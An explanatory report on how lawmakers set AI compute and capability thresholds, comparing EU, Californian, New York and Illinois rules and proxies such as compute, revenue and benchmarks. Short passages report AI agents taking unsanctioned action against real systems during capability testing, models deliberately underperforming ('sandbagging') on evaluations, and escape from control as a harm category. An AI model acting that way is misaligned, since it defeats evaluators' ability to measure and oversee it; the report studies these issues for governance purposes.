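# Setting AI capability and compute thresholds when direct measurement is unavailable

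## What a threshold does, and what cannot be measured when it is set

Governments and AI companies use thresholds, which are lines fixed in advance, to decide which AI models need special care. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer takes on new obligations, such as publishing a safety plan, running tests, reporting accidents or sometimes delaying release. The aim is to concentrate effort on the few models that could contribute to serious harm and leave the rest alone. The main difficulty is that lawmakers care about what a model can do and what harm could follow, but they usually have to set the threshold before anyone can measure either. They therefore rely on a proxy that they can measure in time, usually the amount of computation used to train the model.

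Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on advanced AI on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from 1 January 2028, and must hire an independent auditor every year. These main duties begin eighteen months after the signature, and nobody in July 2026 could test a model that a company would train in 2027. The drafters therefore used a compute threshold, and the law covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

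That number is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. In these laws, a FLOP figure is a total, not a speed. 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, ten times as much as 10^25. A chip running continuously at 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 20,000 such chips would take about two months. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that California's total includes post-training, meaning the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first large run. New York and Illinois count the same way. None of the three definitions mentions inference compute, the operations a finished model uses to produce answers.

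Capability is what a model can do, such as write working software or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, by contrast defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The Illinois law addresses a particular kind of risk, a foreseeable and material chance that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls this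 definition virtually identical to California's and New York's. The definition doesn't mention compute, so a compute threshold has to be justified on other grounds.

The link between compute and capability comes from scaling laws. Researchers who trained language models of increasing size found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, with each tenfold increase cutting the error by roughly the same fraction. Extra compute allows for a larger model, with more adjustable numbers for storing patterns, and for more training text. Models that predict text better have usually turned out to be better at coding, translation and exam questions as well. Koessler and colleagues attribute recent gains in capability largely to growing compute, but say it is contentious how long the pattern will hold. Even where it holds, scaling laws describe average prediction error, not skill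 at any particular dangerous task, and they assume a fixed training method. A developer with a better method can reach the same ability with less compute.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which stronger safeguards are needed. A risk threshold is a limit on estimated harm. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

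Other industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI has no equivalent. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the ideal basis for deciding when a model needs more safeguards, but consider current AI risk estimates too unreliable to base those decisions on.

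Hence the retreat to proxies, and each step of the retreat costs accuracy. Start at the risk end. How much harm a capable model does depends on how many malicious people can use it, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. A model that could talk someone through making a toxin poses little risk on a locked machine with three trusted users. Capability is therefore an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute is one step further off, because two developers can spend the same number of operations and get models of different ability, depending on their data and methods. Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy". Their claim is about the order only. They put no figure on how much accuracy each step loses, and the argument is simply that a proxy for a proxy picks up the errors of both. (The errors could cancel in a given case, but a rule-maker has no way to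 count on that.)

Ease of measurement runs in the opposite direction. A developer knows its training compute early, can test capability only with effort, and can estimate risk only by adding a long list of assumptions about the outside world. Koessler and colleagues accordingly give each kind of threshold its own function:

- Compute thresholds act as an initial filter, picking out models that deserve further scrutiny, oversight and some precautionary measures such as better security.
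- Capability thresholds act as the main trigger for additional safety measures, up to and including a pause.
- Risk thresholds stay mostly in the background for now, where they help to set the capability thresholds.

To set a capability threshold, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is too much. It then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways by which an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. The threshold is the level of ability on each pathway at which the estimated risk would pass the limit without added safeguards. Koessler and colleagues argue that the risk estimate should inform this choice but not dictate it, partly because a firm bound by a strict risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. They also criticise how companies were setting thresholds in 2024, because the companies mostly asked whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm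 and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can put the threshold too low and restrict models that would have done no damage.

### Triggering scrutiny and granting permission

A threshold used to choose which models a regulator examines is much weaker than one used to decide whether a developer may proceed. Koessler and colleagues argue that compute thresholds should serve only the first purpose, because compute is too rough a proxy to show that a model is safe or unsafe. Capability thresholds can serve the second. Under the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2024, work could proceed if a model's abilities stayed below the threshold, or if they rose above it and adequate safeguards were in place.

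Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, used compute in the weaker way, as a trigger for reporting rather than a limit on development. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government before development, report who held the model's weights (its learned numbers) and how they secured them, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

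The EU AI Act separates compute from capability and makes capability the legal criterion. It classes a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if the model has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. A model below that threshold can still be placed in the class because of a test result or a Commission decision. Providers of models in the class must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are heavier than those in the American order, and the compute threshold is a tenth as high.

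New York's law is harder to classify. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the programme's costs. Illinois has a similar clause. In substance, New York's clause is a registration duty, though it is worded as a permission requirement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The state office can ask for more, but none of the listed items concerns how dangerous the model is, so a company with an alarming model could still supply them all. A compute threshold is an adequate trigger for such a duty, but the clause would be much harder to defend if approval depended on the FLOP count.

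### Why nobody can measure the thing directly

The most obvious obstacle to direct measurement is that the model does not exist yet. A duty that begins before or during training has to depend on a quantity the developer knows by then, and compute qualifies because the developer has to budget for chips. New York's drafters relied on this when they defined a frontier developer as a company that has started training a model for which it has used, "or intends to use", enough computing power. A developer can plan its compute budget to within a reasonable margin, but it can't predict with similar accuracy whether the finished model will be able to help make a nerve agent.

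Some precautions also have to be in place before test results are known, because AI agents can take unsanctioned action during the test itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of agents taking such action against real systems and people during capability testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

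Regulators may also lack access to the models. The twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied host no developer of frontier models, the most capable or most compute-intensive models of the day, so they must govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. None of those outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. Governments with more leverage still depend heavily on the companies. In Illinois, large developers assess their own models and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, by default every three months. Testing the public product is a poor substitute for access, because a developer's filters can hide an ability that someone who stole the weights could use in full. Compute is easier to judge from outside. Schwab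 and colleagues used published third-party estimates of training compute to decide whether France and Canada host a frontier developer, and those estimates put France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below California's threshold.

Full access does not help if no valid test exists. Nobody can ethically run the real experiment for the harms these laws address, so evaluators use substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. A model may do well on a substitute but be of little use to a real attacker, or it may fail because the testers prompted it badly. Tests are much more informative in some subjects than in others, but a law that names a test of doubtful validity only replaces one uncertain proxy with another.

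Studies can also take too long. New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they deploy a new model. Suppose the best available study takes eight months, including recruiting volunteers and following them for months, while the developer replaces its model every six. The study can't inform the release it was meant for, and by the time it ends most users have moved to a newer model. If it shows that the old model was dangerous, that is still a strong reason to worry about a more capable successor, but a finding that the old model was harmless is only weak evidence about the new one.

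A legislature can improve access by compelling disclosure or testing, but it cannot create a valid test by law or make a slow one faster. Proxies therefore stay in the law for longer than their drafters may have hoped.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any proxy will misclassify some models. A threshold is over-inclusive when it catches models that do not pose the risk it targets, and under-inclusive when it misses models that do. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, four of them dangerous. A compute threshold that catches 12 models, three of them dangerous, wrongly includes nine and misses one. Lowering the threshold until it catches the fourth dangerous model may bring the total caught to 40, of which 36 are harmless. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Only a better proxy or a second criterion can reduce both at once.

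The California Legislature acknowledged the risk of under-inclusion in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025). It wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

California and New York use revenue to limit which developers owe the heavier duties. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes two tiers: developers who reach only the compute threshold publish a high-level transparency report, while those who also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must create, implement and publish a full safety framework. New York originally defined its upper tier by compute. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment replaced that definition with the same $500 million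 revenue test, which narrowed the group with the heavier duties. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford a compliance department but a weak guide to danger, since a well-funded start-up with an enormous model and few sales would owe only the lighter duties.

Which error matters more depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If it triggers a report and a registration form, over-inclusion takes up some staff time, and a rule-maker can set the line low. If it triggers a ban, the rule blocks harmless models above the line, which is a real loss, and gives dangerous models below it something close to official clearance.

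### The legal thresholds in December 2026

No federal statute in the United States sets a threshold of this kind. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. The closest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would cover only developers training models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would have barred new state duties in some of the same areas. In November Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, but she did not publish the full text.

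California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and New York's takes effect a year later (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026). The EU's lower figure, 10^23, comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, not from the AI Act itself. It is a rough indication that a model counts as general-purpose.

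| Instrument | Number | What it triggers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Likely treatment as a general-purpose AI model, with basic documentation duties | In use; guidance, not statute |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; duties to evaluate, mitigate, report incidents and secure the model | In force |
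| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report; above $500 million revenue, also a published safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million revenue, also a safety framework and a disclosure statement | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million revenue, also a disclosure statement, a safety framework and annual audits | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
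| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notice to the federal government before development; reports on weights, security and red-teaming | Revoked in January 2025 |

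## Choosing the quantity that stands in for capability

Every instrument in that table uses training compute, and the three state laws add a test of the developer's revenue for the heavier duties. Legislators could also have chosen model size, the amount of training data, the developer's spending, the number of users, or scores on standard tests. Each would cover a somewhat different set of models and have different weaknesses. Rule-makers need to decide what a proxy should do before they can compare these options.

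### Tests for a proxy

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, name six features that make a quantity useful to a regulator:

1. It tracks risk, so that a higher value generally means a more dangerous model.
2. It is easy to measure, ideally as a single number that costs little to calculate.
3. It is hard to circumvent, because a developer who lowers the value also makes the model less capable.
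4. Developers know it, at least roughly, before they train or release the model.
5. Outsiders can verify it without seeing trade secrets.
6. It tracks cost, so that the rule falls on developers who can afford to comply.

The sixth feature concerns the developer's budget. At the chip-rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million. A high compute threshold therefore spares most start-ups and university laboratories without a separate exemption.

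They arrived at this list by asking what is useful about training compute, so compute was always likely to do well on it. California's legislature wrote a second list for a different purpose, and it makes a fair check. Section 22757.14(b) of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its website, sets out what the department must consider in its yearly review of the definitions in the state's AI law:

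- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the purposes of the Californian law;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how far developers can tell before training or deployment whether the law will cover them, the earlier the better;
- how complex it is to determine whether the law covers a person or model, the simpler the better;
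- whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three closely match features on Heim and Koessler's list. The first two are about consultation and consistency with other rules, and a poor proxy could satisfy both. If Congress wrote 10^26 operations into federal law, the alignment duty would push California towards compute even if its reviewers preferred another measure.

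The five do not include risk or evasion, partly because another subsection already specifies what the definitions should cover: "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. A reviewer who follows that wording would not count it as an error if the definition missed a small model with a dangerous ability, even though the legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models may appear. The review must also serve the purposes of the law, which include managing catastrophic risk, so a determined reviewer could still consider risk. European law gives priority to prediction. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

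The quantities closest to harm are usually the hardest to measure early. Heim and Koessler would therefore let a crude proxy trigger only requirements that impose little burden and can be reversed, and keep burdensome and lasting ones for more accurate proxies.

### How the candidates compare

The first five rows of the table below give Heim and Koessler's judgement-based ratings, which they describe as a first pass. Their rating for benchmark scores covers capability evaluations in general, including testing by experts. They did not rate the last three candidates, so those entries are inferences from how each quantity works. The table omits the cost-tracking criterion because the candidates differ least on it.

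| Candidate | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Known before training | Outsiders can verify | Hard to evade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | Yes | High | High | Developers budget for it in advance, and cutting it usually costs capability |
| Parameters | Low to medium | High | Yes | High | Medium | Design choices change the count without changing ability much |
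| Training data | Medium | Medium | Yes | Medium to high | Medium to high | Anyone with access can count the quantity, but quality has no standard measure |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | No | Medium | High | Wide use multiplies small harms but is a poor guide to theft or rare misuse |
| Benchmark scores | Medium to high | Medium | No | Medium | Low to medium | Closer to real ability, but a developer can choose the tests or make the model underperform |
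| Inference compute | Medium | Low | No | Low | Low | Whoever runs the model decides how much to spend, so there is no fixed total |
| Training cost | Medium | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium | Follows compute, but discounts, chip prices and accounting choices distort it |
| Developer's revenue or research spending | Low to medium | High for revenue, medium for research | Yes | High for revenue, medium for research | Medium | Describes the company, so it cannot separate its dangerous models from its harmless ones |

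Parameters, the learned numbers inside a model, are easy to count, but the count depends on the model's design. A "mixture of experts" model contains many specialised blocks and uses only a few for each input, so its developer can greatly increase the total without a matching gain in ability. Developers can also delete parameters after training, which is called pruning, often with little loss of performance, and could use this to get under a limit. The amount of training data is also an imperfect measure, because a small, carefully chosen collection can teach a model more than a large careless one, and there is no agreed way to measure data quality. Compute already reflects much of what parameter counts and data quantity measure, because training a larger model or using more text takes more operations, but it does not reflect data quality.

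Benchmark scores come closer than training compute to what a legislator cares about, but a developer can lower a score without weakening its product, whereas cutting compute to escape a rule does weaken it. Heim and Koessler describe companies choosing which evaluations to run, and "sandbagging", in which a company or the model itself deliberately underperforms. Scores also arrive too late for any duty that applies during training.

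Inference compute has become more important since these laws took shape. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. The same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason, and other leading developers soon copied the approach. But inference compute is almost useless as a legal trigger, because one customer may let a model reason for two seconds and another for two hours, and anyone with a copy of the weights can use more without telling the developer. A regulator can still account for inference compute by giving models ample time to reason during testing.

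Another way to improve on raw compute is to adjust it for better training methods. The adjusted figure, called effective compute, is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. It depends on how performance is measured. If the measure is prediction error, effective compute is no better an indicator of danger than raw compute, and if the measure is a benchmark, effective compute has the benchmark's faults. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use it internally, for example to decide when a model in training is due for a safety test, but advise regulators against using it for now. Publishing the figure could also reveal how far a company's methods have advanced.

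### Compute as a first filter

Training compute tracks risk less well than benchmark scores do, and at best slightly better than the other candidates. Heim and Koessler favour it as an initial filter before capability tests, the same role Koessler and colleagues gave it. The filter removes the great majority of models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, which keeps costs down because only a handful of models then have to take the expensive tests.

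Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and investigates further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks. User counts don't measure harm, and a platform with 44 million users may do more harm than one with 46 million, but regulators can decide which platforms the law covers without a long dispute.

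Heim and Koessler want the filter to give regulators sight of the most advanced models and make companies spend enough on understanding them. They would also allow a few precautions to depend on compute alone, most obviously security during training, because a company cannot retrieve a stolen model after its evaluation turns out badly. The developer should be able to drop such precautions if later tests show that they were unnecessary. They oppose using compute as the final test, except for thresholds so high that they affect only a few rich companies.

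In their view, most AI law should apply regardless of compute. A biased hiring tool does harm at any size, so rules should govern how it is used. Copyright and privacy duties should cover all general-purpose models, and liability for harm already done shouldn't depend on how much compute was used to train the model.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, adds that compute has a direct technical link to hardware, so a rule about models could fit together with rules about data centres. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the field was relatively transparent, predictable and centralised when developers improved models mainly by enlarging the first training run, because each advance needed scarce chips and energy that a regulator could track. Those advantages depend on developers continuing to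 improve models that way.

The second stage can correct the mistake if the filter catches a harmless model, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches the second stage. A rule-maker who accepts the filter argument should therefore keep the first duties light and set the threshold fairly low, with the exact level depending on how many notifications the regulator's staff can read.

Heim and Koessler, writing with data up to July 2024, expected any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual, and doubted that improvements after the main training run could let a model skip several generations of scaling. Two months later, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. This makes it harder to assume that models below a compute threshold are of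 little interest, though it doesn't refute the case for using a threshold as a filter, since the larger o1 might still have crossed one.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that legislators have chosen the wrong target for regulation, and that the law should apply to large AI companies as such. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they leave open whether the trigger should count all research spending or only spending on compute.

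Part of their case rests on problems with the alternatives. Compute-based rules must settle awkward questions about what to count, such as whether to include the operations that produced synthetic training data or those lost in a failed run. States may answer differently, so the law could cover a model in one state but not another, and companies will be tempted to exploit the differences. A trigger based directly on dangerous behaviour would avoid the need for a proxy but create a worse incentive, because companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under regulation. That matters a great deal at present because the public depends on these companies for most of what it knows about their models.

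The other part concerns risks that no single model carries. A company may guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It may hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to catch such problems. Dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large one, even if none of them used much compute. Duties attached to individual models would miss all of these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can turn risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. American law regulates many financial firms as whole firms but regulates drugs product by product, because what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous.

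A law about companies is also easier to draft than a law about models, which has to define when an altered model becomes a new one, even though developers alter their models constantly. Companies can instead be required to report at regular intervals and before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whatever they call the result.

Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with only five to ten firms at the American frontier. California's revenue test already includes a developer's affiliates. The wording of Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition is a harder problem. It covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models whose reasoning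 is comparable to typical human cognition, and a company's lawyers could dispute that phrase as much as any FLOP count.

The objection that a small firm may train a dangerous model is harder to answer. At the price estimated above, a company could do a 10^26-operation run for about $70 million, and it would stay below a $1 billion research-spending threshold unless it spent some $930 million more on staff, experiments and other runs. That estimate covers only the final run and assumes a low rental price, but even at several times the cost, a serious developer could stay below the threshold. A research-spending threshold does at least cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, which a revenue test misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that developer-based rules might be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer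 for that case. They argue that such rules would still be necessary, because the leading firms would keep producing risks that nobody has seen before, and they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

How serious this objection is depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to reveal what the leading companies are discovering can acceptably leave out smaller firms. But if the law is meant to keep help with biological weapons away from the public, one missed model may be enough to defeat that purpose, regardless of the size of the company that made it.

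A law can also combine the model-based and developer-based approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which a model's compute brings its developer under the law, and the duties then cover the developer's conduct as a whole. California's law comes close to this. Training one model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a "frontier developer", and the larger frontier developers must publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk.

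### Combining proxies with "and" and "or"

A law can apply to a model or developer only if it meets two conditions, or if it meets either one. Suppose that two proxies each flag 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated. A rule that requires both flags 64 per cent of the dangerous models and only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A rule that accepts either flags 96 per cent of the dangerous models, but also 19 per cent of the harmless ones. In practice, proxies tend to err together (a developer with little money usually has both low revenue and low compute), so combining them shifts these rates in the same direction as in the example, but by less.

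California's heavier duties apply only to companies that exceed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The revenue condition can therefore only narrow the group that the compute condition selects. It serves the cost-tracking purpose on Heim and Koessler's list but does almost nothing to track risk. This is defensible only because the lighter duties still apply to the companies it excludes.

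SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill vetoed in September 2024, combined compute and money differently. Critics had pointed out that as computing became cheaper, a fixed number of operations would cover more ordinary companies. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the drafters responded by also requiring that the training compute cost at least $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition would already have been stricter than the compute condition. As chip prices fell, it would have taken more operations to meet the cost condition. This would have protected small companies, but it would also have exempted models as capable as those the bill would previously have covered.

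Heim and Koessler suggest supplementing compute with capability evaluations, to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers, to catch the most widely used. Neither measure is available when training starts, so both have to be applied later. If meeting any one of the thresholds is enough for a model to be covered, some developers won't know whether theirs is covered until after release. That is a defect under California's third consideration, but it may be acceptable in order to catch models that a compute threshold would miss altogether.

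### Presumption, rebuttal and designation in the EU

The main example of an "or" rule is *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, which classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities (presumed when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP) or if the Commission decides that it qualifies. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler interpret this as a standard that changes as the most advanced models improve, because the drafters would have named a date if they had wanted a fixed comparison.

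The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute, the two weeks can start before training ends. With the notification, the provider may contest the classification by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. A provider might argue, for example, that an inefficient training run passed 10^25 FLOP but produced a model far weaker than others of its size. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model keeps its classification.

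The burden of proof thus lies with the company, which knows the model best. Heim and Koessler approve of this arrangement because it uses compute as a first filter and lets better evidence overrule it. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that exemptions will be rare, and a provider has to show that risk is absent, which is much harder than showing that it is present.

Designation is the route for models that the presumption misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*, which include most of the candidates in the table above:

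- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, which the Commission may also infer from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text;
- capabilities, including the results of benchmarks and evaluations;
- impact on the internal market through reach, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access;
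- the number of registered end-users.

The annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no pass mark. The presumption about business users establishes only one item on the list, and the Commission still has to reach an overall judgement. This flexibility allows it to classify a small but dangerous model, or a mediocre one that is widely used in Europe, but developers cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate their models. Designation is also slower than the compute presumption, which applies automatically, because officials must gather evidence and write a decision that can withstand challenge. A designated provider may ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

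The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power to designate such models. A claim is circulating that it did so in May 2026, but the Commission is not known to have confirmed this. Its page on Article 52 names no models, but this is weak evidence either way because the page only reproduces and summarises the law.

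### Reach and safety benchmarks as further triggers

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, commissioned outside experts to work out how some of the vaguer criteria could be applied. Their studies do not represent the Commission's position. One of them, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote, because counting such readers would put every internet user within reach of every major model.

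Röttger and colleagues are concerned about bias. A model that leans slightly towards one side of a political question has little effect on any single user, but across millions of conversations it may shift public opinion. Such a model need not be advanced, so a compute threshold is poorly suited to identifying it. Röttger and colleagues do not think that reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they consider the lesser harms almost certain to be happening already.

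To measure reach, Röttger and colleagues propose that each company offering access to a model report every month how many people sent it more than some minimum number of requests. Companies would count registered accounts where they exist and internet addresses where they don't. A customer that uses a model through a programming interface may run an app with a million users, so the app's operator would also have to report, which would cause some double counting. The authority would then add up the figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues reject public signs of popularity such as download counts, because they don't measure use, and surveys, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

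They expect the reporting duty to start at thousands of users per company, which would cover hundreds of companies, and they suggest that a model's reach might count towards systemic risk only once it has millions of users. They acknowledge that both figures are guesses, because nobody will know how users are distributed until reporting begins. They recommend starting the reporting several months before fixing the thresholds. They also advise against using a company's size or revenue to decide who reports, because a small company can serve many people. The extra coverage may not be worthwhile, because the duties for systemic-risk models include protecting the weights from theft, which does nothing about political bias, and a wider scope could draw a regulator's limited staff away from the most severe dangers.

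*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual trigger" for the same classification. Capability benchmarks would measure general ability, and safety benchmarks would measure whether a model produces harmful outputs, such as help with a cyberattack. A general test alone could miss a model that is unremarkable at general reasoning but unusually likely or able to assist with one dangerous task.

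Vanschoren proposes two tiers of safety testing because testing is expensive. Every general-purpose model would take a cheap set of capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a minimum, or that were intended for sensitive settings such as medical diagnosis, would then take detailed tests for cyberattacks, weapons and other specific dangers. The authorities would revise the benchmarks about every six months.

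The study leaves unclear whether a model must fail on both counts to receive the classification. If it must, the dual trigger would exclude the moderately capable but harmful model that motivates the proposal. If failing on either count is enough, weaker models also need the safety tests, and the first tier saves less. Tiering only partly resolves this, because a weak model with one dangerous skill, no sensitive use and no sign of manipulation would leave the process at the first tier.

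The tests are also immature, as Vanschoren says. Cybersecurity has reasonably developed benchmarks, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures resistance to requests for dangerous or illegal material. Many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time, so a strict pass mark might classify a large part of the market. A developer can also improve its model's score by training it to refuse such requests, but the model keeps the underlying ability, and anyone who gets round the refusal can use it.

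## Fixing the number: reference models, cost and safety margins

A legislature that has chosen training compute as its measure still has to set a number, and nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a model that can help someone build a weapon. Drafters have instead started from things they could find out: the size of the largest existing models, the price of a training run, or the figure in another government's law. None of these shows where danger begins, so the choice also involves a safety margin, which is the distance between the threshold and the best guess at that point.

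### Above and below GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful reference point for the two best-known compute thresholds. OpenAI did not disclose the model's training compute, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) cites an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations. By that estimate, the threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 was about five times GPT-4's training compute, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 was about half of it.

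Pistillo and colleagues place the American figure among several proposals from 2023 for a threshold above every system then in use. Two came from researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, in testimony to Senate subcommittees. Jeff Alstott suggested 10^26, and Jason Matheny suggested that developers report training runs that reach 10^27. Such a threshold exempts existing models and covers the next generation. The American threshold did this at first. In an early version of their paper, dated April 2024, Heim and Koessler found no publicly known model above 10^26 and described the order's requirements as designed to capture future developments.

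The clause that sets the threshold at 10^26 doesn't explain the number or connect it to any particular danger. In that sense, Understanding AI's commentary on the order, *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, was fair to call the threshold arbitrary. But a drafter who wanted to catch only future models had to set it above GPT-4's training compute, and 10^26 is the next power of ten.

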